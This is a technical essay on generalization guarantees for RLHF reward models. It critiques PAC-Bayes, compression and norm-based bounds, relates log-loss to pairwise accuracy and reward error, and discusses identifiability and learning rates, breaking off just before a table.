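Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, prove a PAC-Bayes theorem for a reward model trained on preference pairs. Their network turns each prompt into random weights on objectives such as safety and honesty, and each response into random features meant to capture qualities such as coherence. The score depends on both. With N pairs, the theorem bounds the ranking error by the training error plus

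√((D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)).

Here D is the sum, over all training pairs, of the KL divergence of the random weights and features from a fixed prior. The paper reports no value for the bound, and a short argument shows that the bound can never guarantee better-than-chance accuracy.

Let d be the average divergence per pair, so that D = Nd. The penalty is slightly more than √(d/2), however many pairs there are. Under the prior, the features of both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, so the model ranks at most half of the pairs correctly. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of d can change the probability of any event by at most √(d/2), so moving away from the prior can raise the training accuracy to at most 50% plus √(d/2). The penalty is larger than this gain, so the bound on the error is above 50% for every network and every dataset.

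For example, if the model separates the two responses by a single feature and gets 70% of the training pairs right, the smallest possible penalty is about 26 percentage points. Adding that to the training error of 30% gives a bound of about 56%. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound avoids the problem because it uses one distribution over networks and includes its divergence once, instead of once per pair.

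Liu and colleagues use the theorem to argue that their method generalizes better than an ordinary reward model. In their experiments, their method was 92.4% accurate on pairs from a dataset labelled by GPT-4, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary model, but the theorem doesn't explain that difference.

### Scoring each pair before learning from it

Reward models are usually trained in a single pass over the data, which makes a much tighter guarantee possible. At each step, the current model scores a pair before it learns from that pair's label, so these scores work like a test on held-out data.

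Let h₀ be the model before training and hₖ the model after k pairs. Given everything that happened earlier, the expected error of hₖ₋₁ on pair k is its true error. The differences between the observed and expected errors therefore average out, and Azuma's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error of h₀, …, hₙ₋₁ ≤ running error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where the running error is the share of pairs that the models ranked wrongly at first sight. Theorists call this an online-to-batch bound. For 160,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.3 points, and it involves neither the number of parameters nor the length of any description. Updating the model in batches changes nothing important, as long as it scores the whole batch first.

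The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from the run, not to the final model. The final model is probably a little more accurate, but a training instability near the end could have damaged it. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of pairs, as in Bai and colleagues' formula, the average accuracy over the run is about 1.5 points below the final accuracy. A run that ended at 70% would have an average accuracy of 68.5% and a guarantee of 68.2%. If the developer decides beforehand to use only the second half of the run, the guarantee rises to about 69.1%.

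Repeated prompts weaken the result because the model may have learned from some of a prompt's pairs before it scores the others, which makes the running accuracy too high. A second pass over the data causes the same problem for every pair.

The online-to-batch bound certifies accuracy better than anything else in this section, and it needs no labels beyond those in the training set. But it explains generalization no better than an ordinary held-out test, because someone has to train the model and record its errors first. It holds for any learning method, including one that merely memorizes. If the pairs were labelled at random, the running accuracy would be about 50%, and the bound would correctly indicate that the model had learned nothing.

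### What the loss curve says about description length

A model's predictions on each label before training on it can also be used to estimate how many bits the model has learned. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with the same pretrained network and the same unlabelled pairs. The sender encodes the first label using the network's prediction, both train on that label, and they repeat this for each remaining label. The receiver ends up with all the labels and the trained model. The total message length is the sum of the log-losses on each label before training on it. Subtracting the length of the message needed to send the same labels using the final model gives an estimate of the information in the model.

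Finzi and colleagues applied this idea, prequential coding, to language model pretraining. The estimated information grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so bits per token fell as models and datasets grew together. Rounding the weights still gave better bounds for the models they tested, but the trends suggest that prequential estimates would give better ones somewhere above 20 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the loss curve is evidence that complexity is low but doesn't explain why.

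If a reward model ends at 70% accuracy, all pairs are equally hard and the model's probabilities are accurate, then a running accuracy 1.5 points below the final one corresponds to an excess log-loss of about 0.013 nats per pair. Over 160,000 pairs this comes to 2,900 bits, which is within the allowance of 4,600 and gives a penalty of 8 points. But if accuracy follows a logarithmic curve, the running accuracy stays the same distance below the final value however long the run is. The estimated information then grows in proportion to the data, and the penalty stays at 8 points. The improvement that Finzi and colleagues found for language models would appear only once the curve for reward models flattened.

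The estimate is not yet a bound, because a compression bound needs an actual code for the model, and that code must be chosen before seeing the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) comes closer by proving that, up to a correction term, the excess running loss is at least the description length of the trained weights. But this code depends on which weights the training method tends to produce on the given inputs, and therefore on the training prompts and responses.

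*Requential Coding* (2026) supplies an explicit code. A student model learns from examples drawn from a teacher, and the code has to convey only how the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), the code's length is roughly the area between the two models' loss curves, and the randomness of the original data does not add to it. With 2 billion tokens of web text, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per token as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Bounds from rounding the weights of ordinary models got worse over the same range.

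Human labels are mostly noise, so a code that uses no bits on noise should suit reward models well. If the teacher gives the preferred response a probability of 70% on a typical pair and the student gives it 65%, conveying one label takes about 0.008 bits, excluding overhead. A student trained on 160,000 such labels would have a description of 1,300 bits and a penalty of just over 5 points. This assumes that the prompts and responses come from a source fixed in advance, because otherwise the code would have to include them too.

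## Experiments testing whether complexity measures track test error

A generalization bound far above 100% could still be useful if it were higher for networks that generalize badly than for those that generalize well. Developers could then choose between models by comparing their bounds. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers, and no complexity measure has ranked networks correctly in every setting. For reward models, a complexity measure would also have to predict accuracy better than scores on ordinary benchmarks, which already predict it fairly well.

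### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. A network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On new images, it scored 86 to 89% after training on the true labels and 10%, the same as guessing, after training on random ones.

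The architecture and the number of parameters were the same in both cases, so a measure that depends only on these has the same value for the accurate network and the useless one. Rademacher complexity is near its maximum for networks that can fit random labels. Explicit limits on complexity don't explain the difference either, since accuracy on new images fell only from 89% to 86% without data augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

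The researchers also randomized only some of the labels, which is closer to human preference data. The networks still fit every training label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a network with no training error on noisy labels has a generalization gap at least as large as the noise rate, however much data it was trained on. If no predictor can exceed 76% accuracy on some preference data, a reward model that has memorized its training labels has a gap of at least 24 points, and any valid bound on that gap must be at least as large.

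### Norms that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on varying numbers of handwritten digits. They stopped training when a network classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a fixed margin. With m training examples, test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43. But the weights' distance from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms grew in proportion to m, so two published norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Each doubling of the data lowered the measured error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by 60% or more. These runs used one example per update, and the mismatch was less severe with larger batches.

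Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no refinement of uniform convergence can give a useful bound. Their simplest case is a linear classifier whose inputs have one part that determines the label and a much longer part that is noise. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, so the weights contain the noise of every training example. With suitable scaling, the informative part contributes 4 to the score for the correct label and a training example's own noise contributes 32, so a training example scores about 36. A new example scores only about 4, because its noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the weights, but the classifier still gets nearly all new examples right.

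Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a sample that is exactly as likely as the original and still correctly labeled. Each example now scores 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier's error on this sample is 100%, although its true error is almost zero. Every sample has a classifier that fails on it in this way. A uniform convergence bound has to cover the gap between the two errors, so it is nearly vacuous even for a class that contains only the accurate classifiers that training produces.

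PAC-Bayes bounds on the trained classifier are also nearly vacuous in these examples. The proofs don't cover training with weight decay or bounds on a compressed classifier. Compression could remove the noise from the weights and leave a simpler classifier with a tighter bound.

### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 complexity measures on trained networks. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. The researchers stopped each run at the same low training loss, so differences in the generalization gap were almost entirely differences in test error.

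The table shows how often each measure was higher for the network with the larger gap. Guessing would score 50%. The percentages are converted from the study's rank correlations, with ties counting as half. The last two columns compare networks that differ only in depth or only in width.

| Measure | All pairs of networks | Depth differs | Width differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 41% | 5% | 41% |
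| Bound from spectral norms | 23% | 5% | 38% |
| Distance from initial weights | 37% | 76% | 42% |
| Path norm (combines the weights along every route through the network) | 69% | 97% | 59% |
| PAC-Bayes, from the random noise that the weights tolerate | 65% | 77% | 46% |
| Sharpness, from the worst-case change that the weights tolerate, relative to their size | 74% | 91% | 63% |
| True gap plus random error of about 2 points | 86% | 86% | 68% |

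The spectral bound misranked pairs so often that reversing it would have ranked 77% of them correctly, more than the best measure in the table. The reversed measure might be useful for predicting test error, but the theory behind the bound gives no reason to expect that.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects that averages hide failures. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory should hold in all the settings it claims to cover, so they looked at each measure's worst case. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, trained each configuration ten times and discarded differences too small to distinguish from chance. In about 1.6 million comparisons covering 24 measures, every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one pair of configurations.

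Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based ones failed for small networks. The effect of depth was harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth increased from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Width had little effect, with only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showing a difference larger than the noise.

Judging a measure by its worst case is a severe test, since even a good measure may fail one of thousands of comparisons. It is the right test for an explanation, but a developer who wants to predict test error may accept a measure that is right 74% of the time.

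Dziugaite and colleagues also note that changing a norm of a network's weights need not change any of its classifications. The same is true of reward models. Doubling the weights of the scalar head doubles every score difference and leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged, but it also doubles the norm-based bound on the head's Rademacher complexity.

### A limit on what the training data can reveal

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that no formula using only the trained network and its training data can accurately estimate the network's true error for all data sources and training methods when the training set is at most half the VC dimension. Every such formula is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for roughly half of the combinations of data source and training method.

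A simple example shows how a figure like this arises. Suppose the training set omits half of all possible inputs, and their labels could be anything. A network that fits the training data and guesses on the rest is wrong on a quarter of all inputs. If the missing inputs had different true labels, the same network could be right everywhere. The network and its training data are identical in both cases, so any estimate based on them must be the same for both. The best such estimate is 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 percentage points either way.

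A reward model with 7 billion parameters and 160,000 preference pairs is well within this regime. An error of 12.5 points would be more than half of a 20-point lead over chance. The theorem assumes noise-free labels, but noise can only make the task harder.

Taking the training method into account is of limited help. If a method can learn certain functions that depend on whether the number of ones among some input bits is odd or even, no formula can estimate its error to within 25 points on every data source. Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds for specific combinations of method and data. For reward models, such bounds require an assumption about human preferences. Testing on held-out pairs avoids the need for this assumption because the pairs provide new labels.

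### The reply from PAC-Bayes

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already accounts for these results. In his view, a good learner can represent almost any function but prefers simple ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the power of each term. It fits simple data with low-order terms and uses high-order terms only when needed, such as to fit pure noise. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds suit such learners because the bounds penalize only the function that training finds.

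These bounds pass the random-label test. Dziugaite and Roy's method gives an informative bound for digits with true labels and a vacuous one for random labels. Wilson repeats the experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a classical method that starts from a probability distribution over functions. It fits every label, but as the share of random labels grows, its error on new images rises and the probability it assigned to the training labels before training, which corresponds to a PAC-Bayes bound, falls.

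The reply is weaker for a model that has memorized noisy labels. Suppose annotators split 76 to 24 on every preference pair. A reward model that reproduces all its training labels must encode their noise, which takes at least 0.55 nats per pair on average. Its training error is zero, so the Occam's Razor bound on its test error is at least √(0.55/2), or 52%, which is vacuous. A sharper inequality for models without training errors gives 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42%, while the lowest attainable error is 24%. More data doesn't help, because the information needed to encode the noise grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The bound correctly gets worse with noise, but it can remain far above the true error.

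Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general objection. Whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and a compression bound is small only if functions with short descriptions in that language happen to fit the data. Wilson answers that real-world data and large neural networks both tend towards simplicity. This is an empirical claim, which the bound neither assumes nor proves. If someone compressed a reward model to 600 bytes and it still ranked 70% of 160,000 training pairs correctly, the bound would hold, but it would not explain why such a short description of people's preferences exists.

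### Reward models that see the same labels repeatedly

The image classifiers in these experiments trained on each example many times, while reward models usually train on each example once. A network can memorize wrong labels only if it can distinguish individual pairs and trains on them, or their responses, often enough. Pan and colleagues argue that the usual training objective forces reward models to memorize wrong labels, because the average loss includes those labels in proportion to their frequency. But if 30% of the labels on some kind of pair are wrong, the average log-loss is lowest when the model gives the better response a probability of 70%, which still ranks the pair correctly.

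The overfitting in the InstructGPT project supports this. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the reward model saw the same response up to eight times in a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. The reward models for scientific hypotheses also overfitted on redundant pairs. But both results come from particular training setups and don't show how quickly overfitting increases with the number of passes or the share of wrong labels.

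### Forecasts from benchmark scores

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, turned 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters into reward models and looked for ways to predict which would do best. They trained each model for one pass on the same small preference dataset, tuned its learning rate separately and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. They then measured that version's accuracy on RewardBench.

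Several of the 33 ordinary benchmarks the researchers examined correlated at 0.8 or more with the RewardBench results. ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, was the most consistent. No single benchmark was good at identifying the best models, so they fitted a regression. It selected five inputs: two programming tests, a toxic language test, an instruction-following test, and the number of parameters. Its lists of the top five to ten models overlapped with the true lists 18% more on average than those from the best single benchmark.

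The ranking result is probably too optimistic, because the researchers fitted the final regression to all 40 models and then ranked the same 40. With so many candidate inputs, some would fit by chance. The regression also predicts accuracy on pairs from unfamiliar sources, which an ordinary generalization bound does not cover.

Still, these inputs are available before anyone trains a reward model. The same study also shows why the architecture alone cannot replace them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 72.9% when reward training started from the raw pretrained model, 84.2% when it started from a version also trained on example conversations, and 80.2% when it started from a version with two further stages of training. The architecture and preference data were the same each time, so a measure based on parameter count or VC dimension would give all three the same value. A measure of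 how far the weights moved during reward training could differ between them, but Ahrabian and colleagues did not include one, nor did they include norms, sharpness or description length.

### An experiment on reward models

Jiang and colleagues' design would need some changes for reward models. With noisy preferences, training every model to almost zero loss would force it to memorize the labels, so it would be better to stop after a fixed number of passes through the data. One could train each of ten base models from several families on 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 pairs, with 0, 15 or 30% of the labels flipped at random, for a total of 90 runs. Saving each model after one, two and four passes would give 270 reward models and also show how fast they overfit.

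The test set would have to be large, because many of the differences would be small, such as the gain of about one point from doubling the data. If two reward models rank a fifth of the pairs differently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.6 points with 5,000 independent test pairs and 0.3 points with 20,000.

For each model, the researchers would compute the distance from the pretrained weights, the sharpness, the length of a compressed description and the running log-loss. They would then forecast accuracy for families of base models left out of the fit, first using only benchmark scores, the number of pairs and the number of passes, and then adding each complexity measure. A measure would be useful only if it reduced the error of these forecasts.

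Researchers testing reward models should also predict the generalization gap separately from test error. The image classifiers had almost no training error, so a small gap meant high accuracy. But a reward model that has learned nothing also has a small gap, because its error is high on both training and held-out preferences. A complexity measure could rank models perfectly by gap and still rank that model first.

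## From log-loss to pairwise accuracy to reward error

Theorems usually bound log-loss or the error in a model's parameters, while benchmarks report pairwise accuracy and chatbot training uses the reward values. A log-loss guarantee becomes considerably weaker when converted into one on accuracy or reward values. A reward model whose log-loss is within 0.02 nats of the best attainable can be 20 percentage points below the accuracy ceiling. Its predicted reward differences can also be off by nearly 2 if true differences reach 5.

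### From log-loss to accuracy

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers response A in some pair, and the model gives A a probability of q. The expected log-loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p. The excess over that minimum is the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Its average over all pairs is the model's excess log-loss, ε. Because ε is measured against a perfect predictor, it includes approximation error, which bounds on estimation error leave out.

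By Pinsker's inequality, |p − q| is at most √(KL/2). The model loses accuracy on a pair only if p and q are on opposite sides of one half. It then picks the minority's choice instead of the majority's, which costs |2p − 1|, and this is at most 2|p − q|. Since the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average,

accuracy ceiling − pairwise accuracy ≤ √(2ε).

*Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) applies the same two steps, deriving a bound for each example and then averaging, to a wider range of performance measures.

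With ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.20. A cleverer proof could hardly improve on this. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair and the model always gives the preferred response a probability just under 50%, its accuracy is 40% instead of 60%, but its excess log-loss is only 0.0201. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) derives the best possible bounds of this kind, and for log-loss they nearly coincide with Pinsker's when ε is small. (The same excess costs less accuracy when most preferences are clear.)

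A different training loss would not change the square root. A strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of such losses, the guaranteed bound on the error in the probabilities cannot shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss, a rate that log-loss already achieves.

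The most favourable of the classical bounds, 0.067 for a linear head on frozen features, does not guarantee an accuracy above 50%. When annotators split 70 to 30, guessing has an excess log-loss of 0.082, and the excess from misranking a pair can be as low as that. An average excess of 0.067 is therefore enough to misrank 81% of pairs and reduce accuracy to 37%, even if the best head is perfect. Guaranteeing an accuracy above 50% would require a bound below 0.041.

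### From log-loss to reward differences

Let Δ be the true difference in reward between two responses and Δ̂ the predicted one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p = σ(Δ) and q = σ(Δ̂). A Taylor expansion gives

KL(p‖q) = ½ σ′(ξ) (Δ̂ − Δ)²,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and ξ lies somewhere between Δ and Δ̂. If all differences are between −D and D, the slope is never less than σ′(D) = 1/(e^D + 2 + e^−D). Therefore

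mean of (Δ̂ − Δ)² ≤ 2ε/σ′(D) = 2ε(e^D + 2 + e^−D).

The table shows the root-mean-square error that this inequality allows when ε = 0.02.

| Largest difference D | Strongest possible preference | Smallest slope | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 to 27 | 0.197 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 95 to 5 | 0.045 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 99.3 to 0.7 | 0.0066 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 99.97 to 0.03 | 0.00034 | 10.9 |

For large D, each additional unit multiplies the allowed squared error by about e, or 2.7.

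The growth is exponential because large reward differences all give preference probabilities close to 1. If the true difference is 5 on every pair, 99.3% of annotators prefer the better response. A model that predicts a difference of 3.24 gives that response a probability of 96.2%. Its excess log-loss is only 0.02, but its reward differences are off by 1.76, the largest error possible at that excess log-loss when D = 5. The inequality's bound is looser, at 2.45, because it applies the slope at the end of the range to the whole range.

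Such errors matter because RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. An error of 1.76 in a reward difference therefore changes the odds between two responses by a factor of 5.8 when β = 1, and by more when β is smaller.

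Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, study online RLHF, in which annotators compare new responses as training proceeds. All earlier bounds on the number of comparisons needed grew exponentially with the range of the rewards, which they trace to the same slope. They argue that the problem is real and not just a product of loose proofs. If annotators always compare new responses with those of a weak starting model, almost every new response wins, so the labels contain little information about which of the winners is best.

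Their algorithm periodically replaces the opponent with the latest version of the chatbot. Suppose a response's reward is at most 1 higher than the opponent's. They prove that the best response's reward then exceeds this response's by at most 20R times the difference between the two responses' chances of beating that opponent, where R is the range of the rewards. When R = 10, the factor is 200, compared with about 22,000 in the bound that uses the smallest slope.

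Other theorists keep the factor small by assuming that rewards are bounded. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) limits rewards to between 0 and 1, which keeps the slope above 1/(2e), or 0.18. Under that limit, annotators never split more unevenly than 73 to 27, so no model can exceed 73% accuracy on any set of pairs. But Meta's safety model matched annotators on 94% of the clearest safety pairs, so some true reward differences there must be at least 2.8.

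### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, so the conversion applies to differences between rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable when several versions of it fit even unlimited data equally well.

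The comparisons form a network in which each response is a point and each comparison is a link. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the error of estimated quality scores, and both depend on how well the network connects its points. In ordinary preference data, no links connect responses to different prompts. The labels therefore contain no direct information about how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another, and any agreement between a model's scores across prompts comes from its architecture and training.

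The constant is harmless for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because it multiplies the weight of every possible response by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. It matters if a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every answer that scores below 2.

A constant difference in reward can also matter in tasks with many steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails. In these tasks, two rewards that differ by a constant at each step can give identical preference probabilities but have different best policies. If a robot loses one point for each step in a maze, it should leave quickly. If the learned reward is two points higher at every step, the robot gains a point per step and should never leave.

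### Equal accuracy, different rewards

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of each predicted reward difference. Suppose a dataset contains three equally common kinds of pair, where the better response's true reward is higher by 0.5, 1 or 2. Model A makes small errors, and model B multiplies every difference by five.

| | Predicted differences | Pairwise accuracy | Log-loss | Root-mean-square reward error |
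|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.5, 1, 2 | 74.5% | 0.537 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.6, 1.1, 1.8 | 74.5% | 0.538 | 0.14 |
| Model B | 2.5, 5, 10 | 74.5% | 1.189 | 5.3 |

Both models reach the accuracy ceiling, but model B's log-loss is far worse than the 0.693 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair. High accuracy therefore guarantees nothing about log-loss, although a low log-loss does give a weak guarantee of high accuracy.

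Model B's error is easy to repair. Multiplying rewards by five has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by five, so a developer who tunes β will compensate for it. Distortions that stretch the reward scale unevenly are harder to correct. Suppose a reward model outputs the cube of the true reward, which preserves the order of all responses. One chatbot always gives answers worth 1.2, and another gives answers worth 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher true average, 1.2 against 1.0, but the lower average under the reward model, 1.7 against 4.

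*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that reward models should nevertheless aim to order responses correctly. It calls a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two responses as the true reward does. Order consistency is enough for best-of-N, where the developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, because cubing or rescaling the scores doesn't change which response comes first. Training that maximizes an average reward needs more than order consistency, unless the chatbot can produce the best response every time.

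Order consistency is also hard to verify from noisy labels. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly agrees with only 66% of the labels. Sun and colleagues prove that if the share of labels a model disagrees with is at most a × b, with a below 0.15, the model orders at least 1 − 4a − b − c of the pairs correctly, where c is the share of pairs on which the annotators are not reliable enough. Even when c is zero, this bound exceeds one half only if 4a + b is below 0.5, which requires a × b to be below 0.016. The model would have to agree with more than 98% of the labels, far more than reward models do on human labels.

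Their experiments are more useful. In over 12,000 training runs, they compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers that look at one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. A separate reward model supplied the training labels, with errors more likely on close pairs. The trained models then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The classifiers generally chose better responses, although the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Choosing good responses therefore doesn't require Bradley–Terry training. But best-of-500 uses only the order of the scores, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the reward values would suit other kinds of training.

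The same study's theory supports labeling pairs of responses with similar rewards, because the conversion factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is one over the slope, is smallest for those pairs. In the experiments, however, pairs of very similar responses to one prompt often produced a useless reward model. Comparing responses to different prompts helped a great deal in that case but made little difference when the two responses already differed widely in quality.

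The theory and the experiments are compatible. A close pair gives the most precise estimate of its own reward difference, but comparing two nearly identical responses reveals little about what makes responses good in general. A reward difference of 2.4, at which annotators split 92 to 8, is the most informative for estimating the overall scale of the rewards. Comparing responses to different prompts would also connect sets of responses that are otherwise separate, though people may find some of these comparisons odd, such as a recipe against a poem.

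Sun and colleagues also bound the excess log-loss of a small network trained on fixed features from a language model. The bound's main factor shrinks as n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of pairs, d is the number of features, and s increases with the smoothness of the true reward. With 4,096 features and s = 4, training on 160,000 pairs instead of one lowers this factor by only about 1%, so the bound is of no practical use at that size, even before it is converted into accuracy.

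### Linear rewards and rare responses

For rewards that are a weighted sum of d fixed features, theorists can bound the reward error directly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, consider the weights with the lowest training log-loss. In its simplest form, their result limits the root-mean-square error of the reward differences on the n training pairs to

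C √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) / γ,

where C is an unspecified constant and γ is a slope of the logistic function. (They take the slope at the largest possible reward. The difference between two rewards can be twice as large, and a later theorem in the paper uses that larger value.)

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, gives a version with every constant specified. For 4,096 features, 160,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.165 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of reward differences. If those differences reach 5, the bound is 25, although no error can exceed 10. If they reach only 1, the bound is 0.84, slightly below the maximum error of 1 from giving every response the same score.

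Going through log-loss gives a tighter bound here because that bound depends on the slope only through its square root. For reward differences of up to 4, the log-loss bound of 0.067 implies a reward error of at most 2.8, compared with 9.3 from the direct formula. Both calculations assume that some weighted sum of the features equals the true reward. Even 2.8 is a large error, because when annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, the true differences are only 0.85, and a model that scores all responses equally is off by that amount.

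A small average error on the training pairs doesn't ensure good behaviour after training either. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem with four possible responses. In it, always choosing the response with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, for any number of comparisons greater than one. The learned reward can be badly wrong about a response that annotators rarely compare, and a policy that maximizes the learned reward may choose that response.

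A numerical example shows how little of this a held-out test may reveal. Suppose one pair in 1,000 contains an odd kind of response whose true reward is 3 below the alternative's, and the model scores it 3 above. This raises the average log-loss by 0.003 and lowers accuracy by 0.09 points. A chatbot that maximized the learned reward would produce such responses whenever it could and lose 3 points of true reward each time. (Experiments with trained chatbots, which a later section describes, also show that accuracy can be a poor guide.)

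Zhu, Jordan and Jiao propose a remedy called pessimism, which chooses the policy that maximizes the lowest expected reward compatible with the data. Responses unlike those in the comparisons are therefore penalized for their uncertainty. With pessimism, the loss in their four-response problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They cite this result as a reason for the penalty in InstructGPT that kept the chatbot close to its starting point.

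### Reward error in neural networks

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to networks that need not contain the true reward exactly. The denominator of its bound on the squared reward error again contains the smallest slope, along with a measure of coverage that is zero if the comparisons don't connect all possible responses. Luo and colleagues note that without such coverage, a low excess risk does not ensure that the learned rewards approach the true ones.

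The coverage condition suits problems with few possible responses. Each comparison involves only two responses, so the coverage measure for K possible responses is at most 2/(K − 1). With a million possible responses, it is at most 0.000002, which multiplies the bound by at least 500,000. A chatbot can write far more than a million different answers to most prompts. The paper's simulations use two responses per prompt, so coverage is not a problem there.

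Chen and colleagues instead bound the error in a network's parameters and seek a formula computable from the trained network and its data. They assume that some setting of the parameters gives the true reward, and that the reward changes smoothly as the parameters change. For each pair, they take the gradient of the predicted reward difference, which describes how that difference responds to a small change in each parameter. The theorem requires these gradients to cover every direction in parameter space, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of their average outer product must be positive. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues call the bound "empty".

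A fully fine-tuned reward model can't meet this requirement. A network with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion directions, and the gradients from 160,000 pairs span at most 160,000 of them.

More data would not help, because different parameters can produce the same rewards. In a transformer, attention scores come from products of query and key vectors. Doubling the matrix that produces the queries and halving the one for the keys leaves every score unchanged. No comparison can distinguish the two settings, so the gradients have no component in the direction of this rescaling, and the smallest eigenvalue is zero for any dataset. For the same reason, a transformer has no unique set of true parameters from which to measure the error.

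The condition is more realistic for small models. Chen and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated running robot, with a reward network of 84 parameters and 100 initial comparisons. They then collected 50 more samples, either at random or to increase the smallest eigenvalue. Random collection raised accuracy from 73% to 77% and the correlation between learned and true rewards from 0.57 to 0.68. Targeted collection raised accuracy to 96% and the correlation to 0.99.

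## Predicted learning rates, clear preferences and measured learning curves

Learning theory predicts how fast excess error falls as the number of preference pairs grows. Depending on the assumptions, ten times as much data reduces it by 90%, by two thirds or by almost nothing. Reward models trained on human labels improve at a rate between these extremes. The measured curves don't show which prediction is right, because the answer depends on where accuracy will level off, which nobody knows.

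### Fast rates and slow rates

If nothing is known about the annotators, the bound on excess error for a class of models with VC dimension V shrinks roughly as √(V/n), where n is the number of pairs, so ten times as much data divides the bound by about 3.2. If the class contains the best possible ranking and annotators are almost evenly split on only a few pairs, the rate approaches V/n, and ten times as much data divides the bound by ten.

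Both rates require a class of limited complexity. Without that assumption, theorists often assume only that the true reward is a smooth function of d inputs. The best attainable rate for the squared error is then n^(−2β/(d+2β)), where the smoothness β is roughly the number of derivatives the function has. With β = 2, this is n^(−0.29) for 10 inputs and n^(−0.001) for 4,096, the width of a typical 7-billion-parameter language model. Some published bounds for general classes of rewards give no rate at all because they contain terms that, as Chen and colleagues point out, don't shrink as the sample grows.

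### Why clear preferences speed learning

Suppose many annotators label the same pair, and a learner picks the response that most of them chose. If the majority's lead in the whole population is u (0.4 for a 70–30 split), picking the wrong response lowers accuracy by u. The expected loss in accuracy is u times the chance that the sample's majority differs from the population's. The table shows this loss in percentage points.

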